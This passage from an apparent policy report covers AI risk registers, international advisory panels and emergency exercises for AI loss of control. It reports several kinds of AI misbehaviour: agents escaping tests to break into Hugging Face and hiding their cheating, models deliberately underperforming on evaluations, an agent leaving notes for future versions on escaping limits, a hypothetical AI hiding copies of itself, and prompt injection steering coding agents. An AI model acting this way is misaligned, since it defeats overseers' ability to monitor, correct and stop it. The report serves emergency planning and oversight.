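Many of the changes to the British register followed specific events. The government added "digital resilience failure" after a faulty software update caused a worldwide IT outage in July 2024. It drew on the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal for its blackout scenario, and on reported attacks for the new cyber risk to the water sector. Learning from events is sensible, but it leaves assessors poorly prepared for something that hasn't happened yet. Before COVID-19, the government based its worst-case pandemic on influenza. It now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread.

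A short history is also very weak evidence that a risk is small. Suppose capable AI agents have been in wide use for three years without causing a disaster. Even if the chance of disaster were a constant 63% a year, there would be a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. The record alone can't exclude even that figure, though the true one may be far lower. An assessor who finds no past cases and therefore enters the lowest score has mistaken a lack of data for safety. Assessors can easily make this mistake when choosing a reasonable worst case, because they must first set aside "highly unlikely" extremes, and an event with no precedent can look like one.

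Defenders of the system can reply that it already has ways to deal with the problem. The register includes a national blackout and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, neither of which modern Britain has experienced in that form. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the maximum because further analysis showed wider effects on essential services. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, officials have also written five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off", and want every department to use them in planning. In the United States, CNAS has urged the government to prepare contingency plans for AI risks before the evidence is complete, since safeguards take time to build.

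The reply is right about the methods, but they are used less consistently for AI. A scenario for 2030 helps a ministry test its policies, but a county's emergency planners can't use it to work out how many staff they would need on a particular night. Scenarios also come without a likelihood, so they tend to lose out on funding to risks that have one, such as floods. Assessors can partly fill that gap by estimating each step separately, as engineers do for reactors that have never melted down. For an AI agent, they would estimate how often it gets out of its test environment, how often it then reaches something important, and how often people fail to stop it in time.

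The agent incidents of summer 2026 could give rough figures for the first two of those steps. The ranges would be wide, and assessors ought to publish them. Even with that uncertainty, the figures are enough to write a reasonable worst case for the national register, such as an agent that disrupts several hospitals while its developer struggles to identify and stop it. Emergency planners could then rehearse this scenario, which would give assessors better evidence on how long people take to respond.

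## Scientific advisory panels

Officials who estimate the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack have to decide which studies to believe. In the 2025 experiments, for example, AI gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory but a large one on computer-based tasks. Few ministries employ people who can weigh such results. Scientific panels compare the studies for them, state how confident they are in their conclusions, and leave policy decisions to governments.

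### Who sits on the panels and what they can see

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI published before December 2025. It is the second full edition in a series started by the governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a team of more than 30 writers, who have full control of the text. The team also published two short updates in October and November 2025, on new capabilities and on safeguards. AISI provides part of the secretariat. The countries listed as nominating advisers include China but not the United States, where most leading developers are based.

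The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created in August 2025, published a preliminary report in July 2026. It had first met only that March. Its members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from any government.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a panel of experts that advises the AI Office and can formally warn it about a particular model.

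| Panel | Who chooses the experts | Evidence they can use | Who receives the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers under a chair; more than 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers | Published research | Governments and the public |
| UN panel | General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years | Existing research, excluding military uses of AI | UN member states, through a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
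| EU scientific panel | European Commission selects up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers | Research, the panel's own inquiries, and developers' documents if the Commission agrees to demand them | AI Office and national authorities |

Neither of the two international reports has a section for signed dissents. Bengio and colleagues describe disputes in the text, such as economists' disagreement over job losses, and use four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The UN panel's members declare broad agreement but don't have to endorse every point. Readers can't tell how many members objected to a particular sentence.

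The two reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and its report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims. When the same warning appears in both, officials should not count it as two confirmations.

### Findings on misuse

Both panels treat misuse as a present problem. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and government-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, and that scams and blackmail using AI-generated content were well documented. They were less sure how common these crimes are, because there is almost no systematic data. They also left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. They reported that AI-written text could change people's beliefs as well as human writing in experiments, but judged that few people were yet using it for manipulation in the real world.

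The UN panel wrote five months later and could consider Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It called this a 1,000% surge, although its own figures imply a rise of at least 1,300%. The error doesn't change the conclusion, but it suggests the panel had to work quickly. The bug count is evidence that defenders found more flaws, not that attackers did. The panel also reported that prompt injection got coding agents to run harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts, which is the highest rate observed and not an average.

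Neither panel gives a probability for the risk from biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues noted that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice. Their panel found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still held attackers back. The UN panel thought AI was steadily lowering the expertise required, but listed the extent of the danger among the questions science could not yet answer with confidence.

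### Findings on malfunctions

The panels use "malfunctions" for what an emergency planner would call accidents. In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems still invented facts and wrote faulty code too often for many high-stakes uses. Agents made this worse because people had less chance to step in before something failed. Bengio and colleagues also considered loss of control, defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

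By July the UN panel was more worried. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it saw growing evidence that agents were already violating their instructions. Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded in September with a short study of the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The study drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The agents had tried to hide their cheating, and nobody had directed the individual steps. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It said that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

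*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter definition in February. The Hugging Face break-in would not meet the February definition, because OpenAI did stop the agents, but it might meet the panel's, because the agents had been getting around their restrictions since May. An official comparing the two documents could therefore mistake the change in definition for a change in the danger.

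The panel drew two lessons from the case. The immediate one was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which a company can fix. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. This second problem is harder to fix. According to a passage of the study quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, developers can often reduce ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent, but a system with the wrong goal may pursue it more effectively as its planning improves. If that is right, security planners can't assume that accidents will become rarer as models get better.

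### How good the panels think the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity weaknesses. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

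The UN panel said part of the problem is that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel also found little evidence on whether existing rules work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few of the people using them measure their effect.

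Incident records are patchy too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information and may have missed confidential channels. Even so, anyone assessing AI accidents worldwide must rely largely on records from a few countries and companies.

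### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's scientific panel can start an official inquiry through a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. The process runs as follows:

1. **Suspicion.** The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's strictest category of models.
2. **Information.** If the panel needs the developer's documents, it can send the Commission a reasoned request. The Commission may then demand them, if this is necessary and proportionate.
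3. **Alert.** The panel sends the AI Office the facts, its reasons and a contact point at the developer.
4. **Decision to investigate.** The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers to look into the matter.
5. **Investigation.** The Commission can demand more documents and, after consulting the Board, evaluate the model. It can appoint members of the panel to help.
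6. **Action.** The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

The experts need much less evidence to raise an alert than the Commission needs to order a remedy. This suits a fast-moving danger because a well-founded suspicion is enough to start collecting better evidence. But the Commission "may" act at the fourth step and does not have to, so it could leave an alert unanswered. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could have sent one even if the Commission has said nothing.

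The Hugging Face break-in would have tested the procedure. OpenAI disclosed it less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the other was unreleased. An alert about the unreleased model would have been harder to pursue, because the Act mainly covers models that developers have put on the EU market.

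### From expert advice to law in California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their team published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and finished the report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out eight principles but does not argue for or against any bill.

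One of the principles was that California should collect reports of "adverse events", a term used in monitoring medicines. Bommasani and colleagues argued that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, so officials need to learn what goes wrong once people are using the models. Existing regulators could act on some reports without new AI powers, and lawmakers could fill the gaps where other reports revealed dangers that no regulator had the power to address.

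SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, kept the idea of incident reporting but narrowed it. Bommasani and colleagues had written broadly of harms that arise in practice, while the law's terms were narrow enough for state officials to exclude the Hugging Face break-in. The law also kept protections for employees who report dangers and required large developers to publish their safety plans.

SB 53 includes less of the advice on outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended third-party evaluation and legal protection for the researchers who do it. The law makes developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any and gives the evaluators no such protection.

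The experts' influence is hard to judge. SB 1047 had already included a duty to report safety incidents, so the idea did not start with them. Their main contribution was probably political, in giving the governor who had rejected that bill a reasoned basis for signing a narrower one.

### Advice to the Pentagon on AI and biology

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological security from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order.

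The Academies' committee concentrated on specialised tools for biological design, not on chatbots. It found that these tools could already design simple structures such as toxins but could not design an entirely new virus, partly because nobody had the data to train a tool to do so. Anyone with a design would also have to make and test it in a laboratory. The committee advised the government to watch for signs of change, such as new data sets linking a virus's genes to the harm it does, and to decide in advance how to respond.

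The committee's statement of what AI couldn't do was out of date within six months. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. They had started from a known virus and kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, so they did not show that AI could design a human disease. The committee's point about laboratory work has held up better, because the team needed a lot of it to find the 16 working designs. A defence planner could also still use the committee's advice on what to watch.

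### Whether panels are too slow, too uninformed or too cautious

Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN panel at its first meeting that it was "in a race against time" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Panels' reports usually lag behind the technology. The International AI Safety Report uses evidence from before December 2025. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, officials will be relying on evidence at least 14 months old. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow between fourfold and elevenfold in 14 months.

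Short updates reduce the problem. The UN panel published its study of the Hugging Face case two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for 40 people on several continents but was still too late to warn other organisations that the agents might have reached. Developers and testing bodies such as AISI have to give those warnings. Panels are more useful on questions whose answers change slowly. For example, a published open-weight model cannot be recalled, and that will still be true in 2027.

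Panels also lack access to secret evidence. Neither international panel can demand a developer's logs or read an intelligence file, and the General Assembly barred the UN panel from military matters. In the Hugging Face case, the UN panel relied partly on METR, so the limits OpenAI had set on METR's inquiry also limited what the panel could tell governments.

Public evidence has the advantage that anyone can check it. This matters for the UN panel because its members include people from the United States, China and Russia, and none of those governments would show its secrets to the other two. A national government can add its own intelligence to the panel's findings. This works well for the US or the UK, but the many countries with neither a testing body nor a large intelligence service will still lack the most important facts about who is attempting misuse.

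The need for consensus can also weaken a warning, because members may settle on wording that nobody objects to. For example, the UN panel's July report says that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The members were blunter in September, when they declared in a press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In the same release, Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This slightly overstates the contrast, because the agents broke into real systems but started out in OpenAI's own training and tests.

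Journalists then removed some of the remaining caution. The panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security, but Hindustan Times reported that it must be treated as one. The panel listed safeguards from other industries as options and made no recommendations, but Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reported that the panel "wants" them. Officials who read only the coverage would overestimate the panel's certainty and think it had recommended the safeguards.

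Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a trade-off in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can keep science and politics apart, because questions such as how countries should attract private investment in AI are political, whatever evidence the panel uses to answer them.

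McNeil's argument has merit because, under its mandate, the panel may not prescribe policy, yet its July report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers. That sentence deserves less weight than the findings on test results, since a panel created by the UN is not a neutral judge of the UN's role.

### Acting on weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may be too late to prevent harm.

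How much evidence is enough depends on what the measure costs and what it could prevent. As a rough rule, a government should act now if

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance of the harm occurring before better evidence arrives, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the measure would prevent and c is the measure's cost. Suppose an attack would cost £1 billion and a measure would prevent half of the loss. If the measure costs £5 million, it is worth taking once the chance of an attack passes 1%. If it costs £200 million, the chance has to pass 40%. The same uncertain study could therefore justify the cheap measure and not the expensive one.

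The rule doesn't account for whether a government can undo its decision. Bommasani and colleagues argue for considering safety from the start because early policy choices shape what comes later, and they give the early design of the internet as an example. For the same reason, an early mistake can last for decades, so a measure based on weak evidence should have an expiry date or a scheduled review.

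Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating" policies, such as incident reporting, that bring better evidence sooner. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on these policies, because the evidence will help show who is right. Reporting does add work for companies, which have to keep records, and for officials, who have to read them.

Governments can also save time by deciding in advance how they will respond to a particular result, as the National Academies' committee advised for biology. Officials then don't have to argue about the response while the danger grows. But the UN panel warned that models may recognise when someone is testing them and could score lower on purpose, so a government that waits for a test result might never see it. The triggers for a response should therefore include incidents and outside findings as well as test scores.

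When the UN panel published its July report, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was a political judgement that the panel itself could not make. It is good advice for inexpensive, reversible measures such as keeping logs and reporting incidents, but neither international panel has offered evidence that would justify taking any single model off the market.

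## Exercises and emergency plans

Governments can plan for an AI emergency on much weaker evidence than they would need to take a model off the market, because a plan costs little and restricts nobody until officials use it. Governments often test these plans in tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through how they would respond to a hypothetical emergency.

### From a report to a plan

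A planner can build a realistic scenario from a reported failure by changing as little of it as possible. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face with the help of stolen passwords. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) found that OpenAI apparently did not know the agents had reached Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly.

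A planner could keep those facts and change the victim. In this invented version, the agents break into a company that runs prescribing software for 20 American hospitals so they can use its computers to work on their test. Their task doesn't involve harming patients, but the software slows down and then stops.

The planner also has to decide what the exercise is for. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* collects advice from professional exercise organizers. Howard Foard of Booz Allen, a US technology company, asks each client why it wants an exercise and looks for measurable objectives. Another specialist warned that participants without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". For the hospital scenario, one measurable objective might be to reach, within 30 minutes, someone at the developer who can stop the agents.

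A facilitator then gives the players news in stages:

| Time | What players learn | Who decides | What they can shut off | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The software company's security staff find accounts they did not create | Software company | The new accounts | Almost none, but the agents may have other ways in |
| Hour 2 | Medication lists stop loading | Software company and hospitals | The hospitals' connection to the software | Staff at 20 hospitals work on paper |
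| Hour 5 | Logs lead to an AI developer's test | Developer | The test and any similar ones | A few days of lost research |
| Hour 8 | Some agents are still running at a cloud company, which can't tell whose account they are using | Cloud company, under pressure from federal officials | A whole cloud region, meaning a group of data centres | Thousands of other customers lose service |

The decision at hour 8 is the hardest. Suppose that shutting the region for six hours would stop the agents but cost other customers $30 million. The hospitals are losing $500,000 an hour, and engineers would need another 24 hours to find the right account. A shutdown would therefore save the hospitals $12 million, which is not enough to justify it. But the agents might also spread to other hospitals and do a further $400 million of damage. If p is the chance of that, the shutdown is worth its cost when

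12 + 400p > 30

or when p is above 4.5%. This leaves out injuries to patients, which could happen either way, since other hospitals may depend on the same region. The players would probably discover that nobody has the job of estimating p.

Facilitators also add obstacles. One consultant told Hurley she might have the chief information officer get stuck in an elevator. In an AI exercise, the obstacle could be a stop command that doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

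Afterwards, the organisers give each gap to a named person with a deadline. The hospital exercise might produce this list:

- **Missing contact.** Nobody had the developer's night-time number. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre collects one from every large developer and rings it each month to check that someone answers.
- **Unclear role.** CISA and the health department each expected the other to lead. The White House names one of them.
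- **No fallback.** Six hospitals had no recent paper copy of their medication lists. They start printing one every day.
- **No power.** No official could order the cloud company to act. Government lawyers draft an agreement for cloud companies to sign in advance, and ask Congress for a power to use if they refuse.

The first three jobs might take weeks and the last could take years. A second exercise, with different staff on duty, would show whether the fixes work.

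### The 2024 exercises and the CISA playbook

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the first US federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which agencies and companies plan cyber defense together, ran the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts took part, from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA and companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir.

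According to CISA, participants in the 2024 exercise worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it. The agency kept the details private, as organisers usually do. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) quotes Clayton Romans of the JCDC as saying that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now". It prepared participants for the cyber attacks of 2024, and probably tested little that would help responders stop an AI agent acting on its own.

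The exercise helped the participants agree on terms. Many of the AI companies were new to this work, so the JCDC wanted them to share a vocabulary with the security companies it already knew. Romans told CyberScoop that an incident might endanger an AI system itself or another system that an AI had created.

CISA ran a second exercise that September and drew on both exercises for its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA, and it includes a working definition of an "AI cybersecurity incident". CNAS called that definition a starting point and wanted a broader one that would distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures of AI systems that spread to critical infrastructure. The agent break-ins of 2026 would fit the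 broader definition more easily.

Plans also go out of date. CNAS found that the US government did not substantively revise its 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan for eight years. It released a draft update in late 2024 but had not finished it by November 2025. The 2015 law that protected companies when they shared cyber threat information with the government lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later. A company following CISA's new playbook that October would have had less legal protection than CISA had expected.

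### RAND's games

More recent exercises have dealt directly with loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game that RAND began in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

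The game begins with a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents are spreading on their own through computer networks around the world and have taken control of factories.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

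Players also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of what to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which is much too broad for that purpose. Many doubted that the government could switch off the affected machines, because private companies own most of them and foreign companies made many of them. Smith and colleagues reported that players wanted a detailed response plan and believed the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

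In the second half, the facilitator told the players that AI agents were responsible, so the game could not show how long real investigators would take to find that out. It could take them a long time, since even with complete records, AISI needed a separate study to explain why its own agent had attacked strangers in July 2026.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control covers 26 later games, played between June 2025 and February 2026 with five scenarios, including one about European energy. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers another seven, in which China exploits public anger over AI and job losses and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players in these games again struggled to identify the attacker in time. They also worried that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication from federal agencies. That would be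 a serious problem in the hospital scenario, where local managers make the early decisions.

AI companies hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot “the day after”*, an Axios story carried by Ya Libnan in October 2026, reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were rehearsing the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyber attack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of their planning was about how to educate Congress and influence the laws that might follow. Such exercises may help the companies, but hospitals won't learn from them whom to call in an emergency.

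### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at exposing unclear roles, missing contacts and plans that need one person to be in two places at once. These findings hold even if the scenario is far-fetched. For example, if two agencies each expect the other to lead, that is a problem whether the attacker is an AI agent, a criminal gang or a foreign government.

An exercise can't show how likely its scenario is, because the organisers chose it. RAND's 26 games, for example, are not evidence that people will lose control of AI. Players may still leave with a stronger sense of danger, since a vivid story is easier to remember than a probability. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, but planners should treat that as opinion, even if the insiders have taken part in exercises.

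Discussion exercises also don't test equipment. A player can say she has cancelled an agent's passwords, and the facilitator will usually accept that. To learn whether cancelling them works, and how long it takes, engineers have to try it on a real system. In their October 2026 practices, the US agencies ask operators to hold drills, and CNAS suggests that the government test AI companies' readiness in the way bank regulators run stress tests. Unannounced tests would be more informative, because a company that knows the date can put its best people on duty.

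### Proposals for loss-of-control emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) applied methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to three AI scenarios, including loss of control. Later proposals describe in more detail how a government would detect and respond to such an event.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), mostly identifies gaps in preparedness. Experts do not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would give the best warning. Detection depends on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, with few independent checks. There is also no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

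Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detection, and governments to track large computing resources. Developers would write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls might not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI system had already gained control of substantial resources. The main legal recommendations are that governments protect employees who raise concerns and consider making incident reports compulsory.

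Two other proposals are meant to supply the missing threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts agree in advance on the signs of a coming attack and watch for them. Its warning levels rise from isolated incidents to the failure of control mechanisms. The incidents of summer 2026 would probably rank low on either scale, because the operators eventually stopped their agents.

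*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed account of containment. It covers only cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost, and divides them into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against attempts to stop it.

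For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems. Against an adversary, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps. Senior people would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

| Class | Limits on infrastructure | Circuit breakers for accidents | Steps against an adversary |
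|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval for some actions | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting network links, denying computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting off power and industrial production |

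In the hospital exercise, the developer's decision to stop its test belongs in Class 0, while closing a whole cloud region belongs in Class 1. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the next class of measures would cause. Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would require extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

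He generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 because of false alarms. If a monitor checks 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises ten false alarms every day. A company could accept this if each alarm paused one agent for a few minutes, but not if each one cut off a city's electricity.

Containment may not end the danger. Gruetzemacher describes a speculative scenario in which an AI system hides copies of itself on home devices and restarts them once news reports suggest that the restrictions are easing. CNAS recounts a Reuters report of a weaker version, in which an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal limits. Responders should therefore search for instructions and accounts that an agent has left behind before they restore a system.

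The main weakness of Gruetzemacher's framework is that it leaves out detection and verification. Officials have to know whether the AI is resisting them to choose between a circuit breaker and an escalating response, and Smith and colleagues found that players could not even tell whether an AI was responsible. A workable plan would begin with steps that are useful whether or not the AI is resisting, such as isolating the system, cancelling its passwords and preserving its logs.

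CNAS proposes that officials write "policy playbooks" in advance for particular AI risks, mainly so that the government can act faster, since a new federal rule can take two or three years. A group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare them, using test results from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Each playbook would list the available legal powers and the steps for alerting senior decision makers. CNAS leaves most of the practical containment work to CISA's separate incident playbooks. It also wants a board with power to demand evidence, so that investigators can find out afterwards what went wrong.

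### Powers to shut systems down

American officials have many emergency powers, but few are suited to dealing with an AI agent. CNAS describes the main ones. The National Emergencies Act lets the president activate more than 130 powers in other laws. One of the most used of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies only when a threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad, so it would be poorly suited to the hospital scenario, where an American company's agents attack American hospitals.

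CISA can issue emergency directives that take effect within hours or days. In 2024 it ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days. These orders generally do not bind private companies, so CISA could make agencies cut their links with the hospital software company but could only advise the hospitals to do the same. The Defense Production Act gives the president broader influence over industry, but its key provisions had expired by the time CNAS published its report in November 2025.

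The export controls of June 2026 restricted foreign nationals' access to a product, so they would probably do little against agents in a developer's own test. CNAS notes that the government has no oversight of what companies' internal models can do, and recommends extending Executive Order 14409's review scheme to powerful models used internally.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm, if existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could probably use them to order a British data centre to disconnect a system, but they would have to draft the order during the crisis unless someone had prepared it beforehand.

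Some proposals in Congress would require a kill switch on advanced AI. They have support from both parties and parts of the industry, according to Ya Libnan, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A kill switch works best when the operator controls every machine the agent is using. At hour 5 of the hospital exercise, it would stop the developer's test but might not stop the agents at the cloud company. It would also do little against a criminal running an open-weight model, who could remove it.

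### China's plan and guide

China has added AI to its general disaster management system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that the country should set up early warning and emergency response for AI.

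The practical detail comes in a guide for companies that offer generative AI services, which a national standards committee called TC260 issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, and gives four levels of severity. It also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of what goes into a model and what comes out. The guide follows the same four phases as China's emergency law:

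1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

An update to the Cybersecurity Law the following month added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to make developers of the most capable models commit in advance to specific safeguards that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They say this is more like a fire-resistant building code than a fire escape. These commitments would strengthen the first two phases, but planners would still need to know what happens in the third.

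| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in national emergency planning | Named in the national plan since February 2025 | AI Action Plan asks agencies to add AI to cyber incident playbooks | National risk register treats AI mainly as something that worsens other emergencies |
| Guidance on AI incidents | Guide for generative AI services, with four severity levels | 2025 information-sharing playbook and 2026 practices for AI agents, both voluntary | Government announced work on containing agent incidents in October 2026 |
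| Power to stop an AI system | Regulators can suspend a public service | General emergency laws and export controls | Temporary emergency regulations |

China's severity levels could help a company decide quickly how widely to alert others. Somani and colleagues found no agreed approach to this among AI companies. But a company that could lose its service has a reason to choose a low level. The Chinese guide is for services, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a private test, as happened in the American and British cases of 2026.

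### Whether planning for such events wastes effort

Sceptics can object that nobody knows what an AI emergency would look like, so a detailed plan will probably describe the wrong one. Hospitals and councils have few emergency planners, who already have to deal with ransomware and floods. The NCSC found that most successful cyber attacks still exploit basic weaknesses, and planning for rogue agents could take time away from fixing them.

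But most of the steps in an AI plan also help in an ordinary cyber emergency. Three of the four fixes from the invented hospital exercise would be useful after a ransomware attack: the paper medication lists, the named lead agency and the agreement with cloud companies. Only the AI developers' phone numbers are specific to AI, and collecting them takes very little effort. The no-regret steps in Smith and colleagues' games are likewise worth taking whether or not an AI emergency happens.

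*Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) traces cyber incident response to systems that governments first developed for hazards such as natural disasters. It also points out that a major cyber incident can be hard to tell from a routine one at first. The same would often be true of an AI incident, so responders will probably start with their ordinary cyber plan whatever the cause turns out to be.

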